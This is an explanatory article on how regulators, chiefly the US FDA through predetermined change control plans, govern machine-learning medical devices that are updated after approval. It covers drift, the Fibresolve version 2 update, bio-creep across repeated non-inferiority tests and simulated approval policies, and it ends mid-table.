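# Governing AI decision systems that change after approval: medical device rules and their use in defence and other high-stakes settings

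## Why a changing system is hard to approve

Governments often control dangerous products by examining them before sale. A manufacturer submits a finished product with evidence about it, and if an agency accepts the evidence, its approval covers the product it examined. This works well enough for a scalpel or a hip implant, which changes little after it leaves the factory. It works less well for machine learning software, which derives its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. The developer can change that behaviour by retraining the software on new data, and often has good reason to. Medical device regulators have the most developed answer to this problem. Other institutions face it too, including armed forces that use software to sort casualties or suggest targets, and welfare agencies that use it to decide who receives benefits.

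### What an approval certifies

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell. Each decision applies to a particular version of a device and a particular purpose, called the intended use. A favourable decision means that FDA has found reasonable assurance that the version is safe and effective for that purpose. The decision does not apply to other purposes, and it applies to later versions only to the extent that they resemble the one FDA reviewed.

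FDA's April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, describes the intended use of software by two factors taken from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a body of national agencies. The first is how much the software's output counts in a medical decision. The output may inform a clinician, drive the next step in care, or itself diagnose or treat. The second factor is how serious the patient's condition is. Together, the two factors place a program in one of four risk categories, from I (lowest) to IV.

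A program might read chest CT scans and mark lung nodules that look cancerous, so that a radiologist can decide which patients need further tests. If lung cancer counts as a critical condition, as melanoma does in the FDA paper, the program belongs in category III. If its maker starts selling it as a source of definitive diagnoses, it moves to category IV even though its code has not changed, because the evidence that it can mark suspicious nodules does not establish that it can diagnose cancer.

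A device can reach the US market by three main routes. Under the 510(k) route, the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the "predicate". De Novo classification is for devices of low to moderate risk that have no predicate. Premarket approval, or PMA, applies to the riskiest devices and typically requires clinical evidence about the device itself. Lawyers use "approval" only for PMA and say that FDA "clears" a 510(k) device, but in ordinary usage "approval" covers all three routes.

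Nearly all medical AI takes the first route. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, found that of the 952 entries on FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices in November 2024, 925 came through 510(k), 23 through De Novo and 4 through PMA. The median review took 134 days for a 510(k), 264 for a De Novo request and 349 for a PMA. By its update of 4 September 2026, the list had grown to 1,614 entries, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), with 335 decisions dated 2025 against 42 from 1995 to 2015. FDA compiles the list by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and warns that it is incomplete, so the true number is probably higher.

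An authorisation certifies less than a patient might assume. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, and found just three that had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. An update therefore usually casts doubt on a measurement of how well the software performs a task, and rarely on a finding that patients did better.

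### Five ways a system can change

Regulators usually start by distinguishing locked algorithms from adaptive ones. Under FDA's 2019 definition, a locked algorithm returns the same result each time it receives the same input, and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan may get a different answer in June than it got in March. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2019) noted that FDA had authorised only locked algorithms up to April 2019. The distinction is useful but too coarse here, because a locked program can still be replaced by a new version, and its accuracy can fall while it stays locked. It helps to ask who or what makes the change, and for the lung-scan classifier there are five possibilities.

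The most familiar kind of change is retraining by the developer. The developer gathers several thousand more scans, trains the classifier on them, tests the result and releases it as version 2. Each version is locked, and the change has a date, an author and a test. The retrained model may find more cancers while the developer's claims for it stay the same, or it may accept scans from another manufacturer's machines. Existing device law can handle this kind of change, though slowly.

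The classifier might also learn in use, adjusting itself each time a biopsy confirms or refutes one of its marks. FDA separates this process into two stages: learning, in which the algorithm works out how to change, and updating, in which the new version goes live. This separation matters for control because a person can intervene between them. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) calls a change automatic if software implements it unaided, and manual if some step needs human action, review or a decision.

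A third possibility is that a system is adapted to one site. A hospital whose patients often carry scars from old tuberculosis may want a classifier tuned to tell those scars from tumours. The 2019 paper describes possible tuning to a local patient population, and even to a specific physician's preferences. But if two hundred hospitals each tune the classifier, there are two hundred classifiers, and a good test result at one hospital is weak evidence about the rest.

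Fourth, a supplier may change a component that the system depends on. Suppose the company built its classifier on another firm's foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which many companies build products. The supplier revises that model, and the classifier starts to behave differently, although its maker has changed nothing and may not know. FDA said in 2025 that it would explore ways to tag devices that contain foundation models, so that clinicians and patients can recognise them. Until such tags exist, an outsider cannot easily tell from the list which devices could change in this way.

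Finally, the software may stay the same while the conditions it is used in change, which is called drift. Suppose the classifier flags 90 per cent of patients who have lung cancer and 10 per cent of those who do not. If 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, it raises 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so half of its alarms are right. The hospital then extends screening to younger adults, and only 20 patients in 1,000 have cancer. The classifier now raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so fewer than one in six is right. Radiologists who learned to trust it under the old conditions may keep trusting it or start to ignore it. A new scanner or a new lung infection could do similar damage by changing the images.

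Drift is hard to regulate under laws that respond to manufacturers' actions. Solaiman (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, observes that device law grew up around locked algorithms, and that adaptive ones can drift without any deliberate change by the manufacturer. The example above suggests that the problem also affects locked algorithms, because its classifier was locked throughout. The device regulation specialist Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that, under US quality rules, a design change triggers new testing after release. Drift involves no design change, so it does not trigger this testing.

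### Freezing and updating

One response is to bar changes to a device after approval. China comes close to this for software that learns. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese regulator's 2022 guidelines require developers to lock a self-learning algorithm once it is on the market, and forbid automatic updates unless the developer resubmits the change and gets it approved. The advantage is that the evidence in the approval file still describes the product used in the clinic.

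If the software stays fixed after approval, patients go without improvements that the maker could deliver, and nothing corrects the software when conditions move away from those of the original test. Reviewing each update does not solve the problem. If a review took as long as the median 510(k), a company that retrained its classifier every three months would have the next version ready before FDA had finished reviewing the last.

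The opposite response is to let the maker update freely, but the original evidence then applies less and less to the product in use. By version 6, the product may share little with the tested version 1 beyond a name and a label, and a clinician who reads the published accuracy figure is reading about a program that no longer runs anywhere. Steady overall accuracy would not solve this, because two versions with the same average can fail on different patients.

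Whether it is worse to freeze an approved device or to let its maker change it freely depends on how fast the device's surroundings change and how far the maker's own testing can be trusted. Freezing does little harm if scanners and patients stay the same and the maker tests carelessly, but a lot if they change every year and the maker tests well. Because these conditions vary between devices, a general rule either way will be wrong for many of them, which is a reason to look for an arrangement that permits specific changes under specific conditions.

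### The US response since 2019

Before 2019, the US rules dealt with changes one at a time. A company that modified cleared software had to decide whether the change created or altered a risk of significant harm, affected a safeguard against such harm, or significantly affected clinical performance. If it did, the company might have to make a new submission; otherwise it recorded its reasoning and made the change without one. FDA expected many changes to AI software to involve retraining or a new model architecture, and to need review. It also acknowledged that the traditional system was not designed for adaptive software.

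The paper proposed that FDA review some changes before they were made. The maker would describe the changes it expected to make, a "region of potential changes" around the original device, and the procedure for making each one safely. FDA would review both along with the device. Later changes that stayed within the region and followed the procedure would need only documentation. Under the proposal, such plans could cover certain changes related to intended use, such as going from spotting early signs of a disease to helping with a definitive diagnosis of it. They could not cover changes such as turning a program for managing the healing of scars into a detector of melanoma. Current rules are stricter and do not allow a change plan to alter the intended use.

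FDA warned in 2019 that it might need new powers to put the idea fully into effect. It confirmed its direction in an action plan in January 2021, and Congress supplied an explicit legal basis on 29 December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, does not mention AI. It provides that a change to a PMA or 510(k) device needs no new application if the change is consistent with a plan FDA has already authorised. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company cannot get a weak product authorised by promising to improve it. FDA may also require that the plan set performance requirements for the changes and provide for notification if the device does not function as intended.

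Under the 510(k) route, a company shows that its new device is equivalent to an older one, called the predicate. Section 515C allows only the version that existed before any changes under the plan to serve as a predicate. Otherwise, a competitor might claim equivalence to an updated version that FDA had never examined, and a third company might then claim equivalence to the competitor's device.

FDA published draft guidance on these plans for AI devices in April 2023 and a final text in December 2024. It issued the version now in force, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. The guidance applies to all three routes to market. It only makes recommendations, so a company may satisfy the statute in another way. FDA has not yet settled how it will treat generative AI, which produces text or images in reply to open-ended requests.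 It published a discussion paper on the subject in August 2026 and took comments until 19 October.

US regulation of devices that change now relies on three mechanisms:

- A predetermined change control plan, or change plan for short, is a document that FDA authorises with the device and that lists future modifications and how the maker will test each one, so that they need no new application.
- Post-market monitoring means collecting evidence about a device after it has entered use, and acting on that evidence.
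- A recall corrects or removes a marketed device that breaks the law or endangers health, and for software it is often a patch.

A change plan covers the changes the maker intends to make. It does not cover drift or unannounced changes by a supplier, which the other two mechanisms have to handle.

### When people disagree about the right answer

All three mechanisms depend on someone being able to tell a better version from a worse one. With the lung-scan classifier this is possible in principle, because doctors can check whether a nodule was cancer through a biopsy or a few years of follow-up. Even here, someone has to make a value judgement about how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more tumour.

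Other systems are harder to check against facts because they are value-laden. Their outputs depend on how competing goods or harms are weighed, and informed people disagree about the right answer. Consider software that ranks casualties for a field hospital with one operating table. The first casualty has a 10 per cent chance of survival without immediate surgery and 30 per cent with it. The second has a 50 per cent chance without it and 90 per cent with it. A rule that puts the worst-off patient first would choose the first casualty, while a rule that aims to save the most lives would choose the second, because surgery adds 40 percentage points to that casualty's chance of survival instead of 20. Experienced surgeons could agree on all four figures and still disagree about the ranking. An update that switched the software from one rule to the other would change who gets immediate surgery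 without changing the accuracy of the survival estimates, so a test of those estimates would not detect it.

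## How a plan of permitted changes works

FDA reviews a change plan before the maker has built any of the updates, so the plan depends on tests set in advance. The maker of a device that assesses lung nodules can set such a test because doctors can eventually find out whether the device was right.

FDA's December 2024 guidance divided a plan into three parts: a description of the modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The current edition, from August 2025, has the same three parts. It also contains a flowchart for handling updates and example scenarios, according to the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

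A plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. Smaller changes go through the company's quality system, its documented procedures for controlling design and manufacture. At a webinar in January 2025, FDA officials stressed that plans are optional, so a company can keep submitting each significant change for review.

FDA authorises a plan only if it is satisfied with the device and with every change the plan lists. It expects some discussion with the company, and if problems with the plan remain, it may authorise the device once the company withdraws the plan. A device on the market without a plan may therefore have been submitted with one.

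### What goes on the list

FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. For example, a company might plan to retrain its lung classifier on new scans from the same population. The aim might be to raise sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the device flags) from 85 to 90 per cent without lowering specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it leaves unflagged). A plan to "improve accuracy" would be too vague.

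Retraining of this sort, on more of the same type of data, is the simplest kind of change that FDA considers suitable. A company may also plan to accept new inputs, such as images from another make of scanner or the patient's age, or to adapt the device to a subgroup of the patients it already covers, once it has enough data about them. None of these changes may alter the intended use. FDA also expects nearly all of them to stay within the "indications for use", a more detailed statement of the conditions and patients a device is for, because it finds changes to the indications hard to judge in advance. It allows some exceptions, such as naming an additional device that the software can work with.

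For each change, the company states whether it will be automatic or manual. FDA is willing to consider automatic changes but suggests that companies limit their extent. So far, automatic changes are mostly theoretical. Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025), a law firm's account of an industry conference, reported that more than 1,000 AI devices had been authorised and that all of them were locked. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing adaptive medical AI, likewise describes marketed devices as generally locked after authorisation. In practice, then, a change plan permits a series of locked versions, and someone at the company decides when to release each one.

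The company also states whether a change will be global, with the same update going to every device, or local, with different versions for different hospitals or patients. If it wants local changes, it must explain which local conditions justify them. The protocol matters more for local changes, because the company cannot test a hospital's version until it has built it. FDA can only judge whether the protocol would produce a good version wherever the company applied it.

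### The protocol

In the modification protocol, the company describes how it will make each change and what result the change must achieve. FDA asks that the protocol cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. If a plan contains several changes, FDA suggests a table that links each one to its methods, so that no change goes untested.

The data component covers three sets of cases. Developers build the model with training data, choose between candidate versions with tuning data, and measure the chosen version with test data. They must not use the test data during development, since a model can learn the quirks of particular cases and then look better than it is. The same problem arises if a team tries ten versions on the same test patients and keeps the best, because the winner is partly the version that happens to suit those patients. FDA therefore asks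 companies that plan to reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it. It also generally wants test data to come from several sites that did not supply the training data.

Someone also has to establish the right answer for each test case. FDA calls the method for doing this the reference standard. The answer might come from a biopsy or from the joint opinion of several radiologists. If clinicians supply it, the company should specify how many will take part, what qualifications they need and how it will settle disagreements.

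The retraining component covers which parts of the model may change and what will prompt retraining. A company might retrain every six months, after gathering a certain number of new cases, or when it sees signs of drift.

For performance evaluation, the company sets its measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria, which are the results an update must reach before release. FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. The comparison with the original matters because performance can decline over a series of updates even when each one looks acceptable compared with the version before it.

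Many updates are meant to improve one measure without making another much worse. For these, the plan needs a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss allowed on the second measure. One of FDA's examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. Its maker wants to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a margin of the original device's. FDA leaves the numbers blank, but suppose the original catches 90 per cent of unstable patients, the margin is 3 percentage points, and the retrained version catches 89 per cent in testing. If the test is large, the true difference might plausibly lie anywhere from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 0.5. The version passes because even the largest loss in that range is within the margin. A smaller test with the same 89 per cent result might leave a range from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 3, and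 the version would fail.

A version that passes such a test may still be slightly worse at catching unstable patients. By agreeing to the margin, FDA and the company accept a small loss of sensitivity in exchange for fewer false alarms. This is a fairly narrow value judgement, and they make it before anyone knows how the new version performs.

If an update misses its criteria, the company must record the failure and leave the change out. As an exception, FDA lets the company test again if it investigates and finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, such as a batch of corrupted image files. This is sensible, since a faulty test shows little about the software, but it leaves a company that wants to release an update to judge why the update failed.

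The last component, update procedures, covers installation, communication with users and monitoring after release. FDA asks companies whether they have criteria for a rollback, which returns devices to an earlier version, but only "if applicable". It can therefore authorise a plan that has no provision for undoing an update.

### Adding up the effects

The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the planned changes. FDA asks the company to compare the unchanged device with versions that each include only one change, and to explain how the tests in the protocol address the risks, including the risk of bias against some patients. The company should also discuss how the changes would affect one another and what their combined effect would be.

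Changes that are harmless alone may cause harm when combined. Suppose the maker of the lung classifier plans to retrain it and to support a second brand of scanner. The original model might work well on the new scanner's images. The retrained model might do better on the old scanner but worse on the new one, because all its additional training data came from the old scanner. Testing each change separately against the original device would miss this problem.

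The company also has to write the assessment before it has made any of the changes, so it can only predict their combined effect. Three optional changes allow eight possible versions of the device, counting the original, and ten allow 1,024. This is a good reason to keep the list short, which also saves reviewers time.

### Deciding whether an update may go out

When an update is ready, the company checks whether the change is on the plan's list, whether it followed the protocol, and whether the results met the acceptance criteria. If so, the company records the change and its reasoning in the quality system and releases the update without separate FDA approval.

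If the change is not on the list, the ordinary rules apply, and the company must submit the change for review if it is significant. If the change is on the list but the company departed from the protocol, it will probably need a new submission, because every change on the list is significant. FDA gives the example of software that recommends ventilator settings. Its maker retrained the model as planned but had to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it had not shown by the agreed test that the update was good.

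FDA's guidance contains six hypothetical devices, each with changes on both sides of the line:

| Device | Permitted under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitoring software | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within the margin | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software for primary care | Use on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | Use with a thermographic camera, or a version for patients themselves |
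| Ventilator settings software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition, at selected sites | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Ultrasound assistant for shoulder scans | Retraining that raises both sensitivity and specificity | An unlisted claim of better performance in some of the children it already covers |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of a collapsed lung |
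| Imaging system that highlights possible cancers, sold with an imaging drug | Processing that is 20 per cent faster and equally accurate | Use in patients outside the intended population, or with a different drug dose |

Several of the changes in the right-hand column look like improvements. In the feeding-tube example, the new function detected collapsed lungs with the same sensitivity and specificity as the original function had for misplaced tubes, but it still needed a submission. Whether a change needs a new submission depends on whether FDA has already reviewed the change and its test. A company that did not foresee a useful change has to go through the ordinary process, however safe the change turns out to be.

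A device that departs from the plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded", the statutory terms for products that companies may not sell, and FDA can seek a seizure or a court order. A company may still choose not to make a listed change, or submit it for ordinary review instead.

A company can generally change the plan only through a new submission, because the plan would do little to limit a company that could loosen its own acceptance criteria. FDA expects a device to have one plan at a time, and later submissions can replace that plan with a new version.

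Under section 515C, an updated version of a device cannot serve as a predicate unless, FDA explains, the company later obtains a new 510(k) clearance for the device with its updates included. For that clearance, FDA needs to understand how the device performs by then, and the company must summarise the changes, but FDA does not intend to re-examine whether they were adequate. An update can therefore become part of the standard for other companies' products without FDA having reviewed the full test results behind it.

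### What users learn about an update

The FDA guidance recommends that companies use a device's labelling, which includes its instructions, to tell users that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, and that updates may change its performance, its inputs or how they should use it. After an update, companies should describe in the labelling what changed, how the device now performs, and the data and tests that support the change. They should leave out planned changes that they have not yet made, since a doctor might assume that the device already has them.

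FDA also recommends a public summary of the planned changes, the test methods, the performance each update must reach and how users will hear about it. Companies may withhold trade secrets.

A harder problem is what to do about patients whom an earlier version has already assessed. The retrained lung classifier might flag a nodule that the earlier version did not flag a year ago. FDA does not prescribe an answer, but it asks companies to consider whether they will run old cases through the new version where the data still exist, and whether they will tell anyone if the results differ in a clinically important way.

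### A real update: Fibresolve version 2

IMVARIA's Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. More than 200 other lung diseases can resemble IPF, and experts often disagree about the scans. When a scan is inconclusive, a surgeon may have to remove a piece of lung for examination, which carries some risk of death. In 2024 the FDA authorised version 1 through the De Novo route, together with a plan of permitted changes. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the update that followed.

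Version 1 used only the CT scan. Version 2 adds a second model, which also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). The software combines the outputs of the two models. If any of the additional information is missing, it uses version 1. The developers trained the second model on the same patients as version 1, and had the additional information for 63 per cent of them.

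Under the plan, version 2 had to exceed the same minimums as the original, 30 per cent for sensitivity and 80 per cent for specificity. It also had to be non-inferior to version 1 on both measures, with a margin of 10 percentage points. The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had IPF and 217 had other lung diseases. The reference standard was a diagnosis by a group of specialists, who had surgical tissue to examine in 284 cases.

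Version 2 passed. Its sensitivity was 44.6 per cent, against 41.0 per cent for version 1, and its specificity was 88.0 per cent, against 86.6 per cent. It detected 37 of the 83 IPF cases instead of 34, and raised 26 false alarms instead of 29. The plausible range for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, and for specificity from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 3.7. Neither range comes close to a 10-point loss.

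This is good evidence that version 2 is not much worse than version 1 on these patients, but weak evidence that it is better. The two versions disagreed on only 10 patients, and the published totals imply that version 2 was right on eight of them and version 1 on two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues call the gain modest and not statistically significant. On the 137 patients with thin-slice scans, the type the device is meant for, version 2 found one more case of IPF and raised two fewer false alarms. Both versions found only 11.8 per cent of the IPF patients whose lungs still worked well, so the additional information did not help with mild or early disease.

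These were also the same 300 patients whose scans had supported the authorisation of version 1. Reusing them has an advantage, because a difference between the two versions cannot be due to a difference in patients. None of the 300 was in the training data. But version 1's results on this group were already known, and this can influence how developers design the next version even if they never look at an individual case. The scans also came from two US sites and were collected no later than 2018, so they show little about how version 2 performs on newer scanners or at other hospitals. The paper acknowledges that the test is no substitute for an independent study.

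IMVARIA, the manufacturer of Fibresolve, is among the authors' affiliations, and the authors describe Fibresolve as their own development. The full design and training procedure are proprietary, and other researchers have to ask for the case-level results. None of this makes the figures wrong, but IMVARIA helped design the update, test it and report the outcome, and under a change plan it did not need anyone else to approve the result. Patients are therefore protected mainly by the criteria that FDA accepted beforehand, so it matters how strict those criteria were.

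The limits were fairly loose. A version with a true sensitivity of 32 per cent would be within the 10-point margin and above the floor of 30 per cent, yet it would find about a fifth fewer IPF cases than version 1. The team based the margin on the uncertainty in version 1's own results, where the plausible range for sensitivity reached down to 31 per cent. That is a statistical reason for choosing 10 points, but it does not settle the clinical question of whether a loss of nearly 10 points would be acceptable to patients.

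Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that improvements like this one could previously take years to reach patients. FDA's review would account for only part of that delay, since the median 510(k) review takes less than six months. The larger saving probably comes from comparing versions on an existing set of patients instead of commissioning a new clinical study for each version. Reusing patients is much of the reason the update was quick and cheap to validate, but it is also the main weakness of the evidence.

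### How many plans exist

Few companies have taken up the option. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of the 794 they found, 43 (5.4 per cent) had an authorised predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The earliest plan dated from the third quarter of 2023.

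*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) gives a much higher rate for 2024 alone, 16.7 per cent (28 of 168 devices). The two counts are hard to reconcile. If 28 of the 43 plans dated from 2024, only 15 would be left for 2023 and 2025 together, although FDA authorised far more AI devices in 2025 than in 2024. The two teams may have defined a plan differently. The rate for April 2026 falls between the two studies' rates, with plans for 3 of 27 newly authorised AI devices, according to *April 2026* (2026), a monthly review by the consultancy Innolitics. There had been two plans in March. Anumana, which makes software for reading heart traces, obtained a plan in both months.

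Of the 28 plans from 2024, 15 were for radiology devices, 4 for neurology and 3 for anaesthesiology. The kinds of change the plans permit would be more useful to know, but they are hard to establish from the public record. About a tenth of the 43 plans that Dabek and colleagues found had no published list of modifications, and 28 per cent lacked at least one of the four elements the team looked for: the list, the protocol, the impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. Of the notification plans, 70 per cent relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, 33 per cent on messages in the software and 30 per cent on writing to users directly, with some using more than one method. A doctor who has used a device for two years has little reason to reread the instructions, so a revised label alone could easily go unnoticed.

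It is unclear why so few companies have plans. Dabek and colleagues call the low number a possible missed opportunity and conclude that there are unidentified barriers. Morgan Lewis points to the extra work a plan requires before the first submission. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a European proposal for similar plans, adds that companies with innovative devices often cannot anticipate their changes that early. Some companies may also have dropped a plan during review, and others may not be planning significant changes. The low number means that the evidence about how the mechanism works comes from few devices, but it does not by itself show that the mechanism works badly.

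### Approving the company instead

Before it settled on change plans, FDA tried assessing the company instead of each product. In 2017 it started the Software Precertification Pilot Program, or Pre-Cert, with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Samsung. FDA would appraise how well a company designed, tested and monitored its software. A company that did well could then bring products to market after a shorter review, or with no review for some low-risk products. In return, it would share data on how its products performed in use.

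This would suit software that changes often, because a company that FDA trusted would not need to predict its updates. But a good organisation can still make a bad product. A company's record with fitness trackers is weak evidence that it can build a cancer detector, and even a company with an excellent record in cancer detection may release a faulty update. A change plan at least requires a test of the update itself.

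The pilot ended in September 2022, mainly for legal reasons. US law lets FDA authorise devices but gives it no general power to approve a company's future products. FDA therefore had to test the approach on products going through the De Novo route, and companies offered few suitable ones. A De Novo decision also creates a device category that other makers can use, so FDA could not reserve the lighter treatment for the companies it had appraised. It concluded that the approach would need new legislation.

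*Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance* describes FDA's 2021 action plan for AI software as an evolution of its earlier programmes, including Pre-Cert and its focus on the organisation. Like Pre-Cert, change plans depend on the quality of the company, since it tests its own updates. FDA must refuse a plan in a PMA application if the maker's methods or facilities break the quality rules. Most medical AI takes the 510(k) route, where FDA can withhold clearance on this ground only if the failings are substantially likely to create a serious risk to health. Congress wrote change plans into law three months after the Pre-Cert pilot ended, but it did not give FDA the power to certify companies.

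## How repeated updates can erode performance

A test that works well for a single update under a change plan may still let a device get worse over a long series of updates. Each test permits a small loss in performance, and these losses can add up. Each test also has some chance of passing a bad update by luck, so the risk of approving at least one grows with the number of tests. If the company keeps testing on the same patients, the results become less trustworthy.

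### What a non-inferiority test shows

A company uses a non-inferiority test to show that a new version is not worse than a comparison version by more than an agreed margin, δ. The test starts from the assumption, called the null hypothesis, that the new version is worse by δ or more. This can be written as p_new ≤ p_old − δ, where p_new and p_old are the true performance of the new and comparison versions. The new version passes only if its results would be very unlikely under that assumption.

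The error rate, which is often 5 per cent, limits how often a version that is worse by δ or more can pass. At that rate, a version that is worse by exactly δ passes at most one time in 20, and a version that is worse by more than δ passes less often.

The tester checks that the whole range of plausible values for the true difference is within the margin, as in the intensive-care example, so a lack of data counts against the update. It would be a mistake to release an update just because a test detected no harm, since a small test detects very little. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) compare two release rules for an update that is truly 20 points worse, with a margin of 5 points and a fairly imprecise test. Releasing the update unless the test detects harm would let it through about 56 per cent of the time, compared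 with less than 0.1 per cent for a non-inferiority test.

### How permitted losses add up

Suppose a company compares each version only with the one before it and accepts a drop in performance of up to a margin δ. If the original performs at level p, the first update can fall to p − δ and the second to p − 2δ, because the second is compared with a version that has already lost δ. After k updates, performance can be as low as p − kδ. With a margin of 10 percentage points, a device that is initially right for 80 per cent of patients could fall to 70, 60 and then 50 per cent in three updates, which for a yes-or-no question is no better than tossing a coin.

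This is the extreme case, because a version that has lost the full margin has only a 5 per cent chance of passing, and three such passes in a row would be very unlikely. But a version that has lost 8 points will usually pass if the test is large enough, and three such losses would take the device from 80 to 56 per cent.

Statisticians call this gradual loss of performance bio-creep. The term comes from drug trials, where the same thing can happen if researchers test each new drug against the latest one that passed a non-inferiority test.

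Bio-creep can happen even when a company acts in good faith. The company might drop an input that is expensive to collect, or accept slightly lower sensitivity in return for fewer false alarms. Suppose one update loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 points of specificity, and the next does the reverse. Each update improves one measure and keeps the loss on the other within a 5-point margin, but together they leave the device 1.25 points worse on both. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), FDA's guidance calls for companies to verify that an update does not degrade specifications it was not meant to change. If that check also allows a margin, small losses can still pass it.

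The simplest remedy is to compare every version with the original. Any version that falls below p − δ will then fail its test, apart from the occasional error, however many updates came before it. In the example above, the limit would be 70 per cent. The plan can also set an absolute floor, such as 75 per cent. The Fibresolve update had to meet both kinds of limit. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes two updating procedures, developed by FDA and the University of California, San Francisco, that guarantee non-inferiority to the original model. In a study of predicting chronic lung disease, both also performed better than the original.

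However, comparing updates only with the original does not protect later improvements. If a device has risen from 80 to 92 per cent, its maker could release a version that scores 71 and still be within 10 points of the original. This is a good reason to compare each update with both the original and the latest version, as FDA recommends. Zhang and colleagues mention another option, a budget for the total loss across updates. If the budget is 10 points and the first update uses 4, 6 points remain for all later updates.

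### How errors add up

Suppose a company proposes 20 unacceptable updates, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing an independent test. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. Comparing each update with the original does not remove this risk, because any comparison can pass an unacceptable update by mistake.

The risk is smaller for a company whose updates are mostly good, but a regulator cannot identify those companies in advance. The risk also arises within a single update if the company builds many candidates and releases any that passes. When Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly too harmful, at least one passed in 97.5 per cent of trials. Dividing the permitted error rate among the candidates reduced this to 3 per cent.

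The same division works across updates. A company that plans 20 tests and wants a total risk of at most 5 per cent can run each at an error rate of 0.25 per cent. If it does not know how many updates it will make, it can give each test a smaller share than the last. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) makes each share proportional to 1/r², where r is the update number. The first test then gets about 3 per cent, the second 0.76 per cent and the tenth 0.03 per cent, and the sum never exceeds 5 per cent.

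*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) applies a budget of this kind to an unlimited series of updates and argues that this rules out bio-creep, which is true only in a narrow sense. The method limits the chance of ever wrongly declaring an update safe, but an update counts as safe if it performs worse than the version it replaces by less than a stated tolerance. With a tolerance of 1 point, 20 updates correctly declared safe could together lower performance by almost 20 points. A company therefore needs to limit the total loss as well as the chance of error.

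### The first comparison of approval policies

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) brought the idea of bio-creep from drug trials to medical AI in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They were responding to the FDA's 2019 discussion paper, which proposed change plans but did not specify how the tests should work. In their simulations, a company regularly proposes new versions of a yes-or-no classifier, and an approval policy determines which ones to release. An update is acceptable if it is non-inferior on both sensitivity and specificity, with a margin of 5 points, and better on at least one.

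Two of the policies, BAC ("bad approval count") and BABR, control errors over time. BAC treats an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier, so a slow decline counts as an error even when each step is small. The policy tests a new version against the approved versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. Because the new version must pass every comparison, the extra comparisons do not increase the risk of a wrong approval.

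BAC also has an error allowance, which in the simulations capped the expected number of bad approvals within a window of 15 time points at 0.2. Each proposal uses up part of the allowance, and that part becomes available again once the proposal is outside the window.

Under BABR, short for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", an approved version that proves superior to the current benchmark becomes the new benchmark, and the company's allowance grows. Feng, Emerson and Simon did not base the reward on the number of approvals, because a company could raise that number by switching back and forth between two equally good versions.

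They ran each scenario 50 times. The table gives sensitivity in per cent for three of the scenarios. The results for specificity were mostly similar.

| Policy | Which updates it approves | Final result when proposals slowly got worse | Final result when proposals rose and fell | Average over time when the company retrained on growing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 |
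| Blind | All | Not reported | 71.1 | 92.2 |
| Reset | Those acceptable compared with the latest version | 71.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 |
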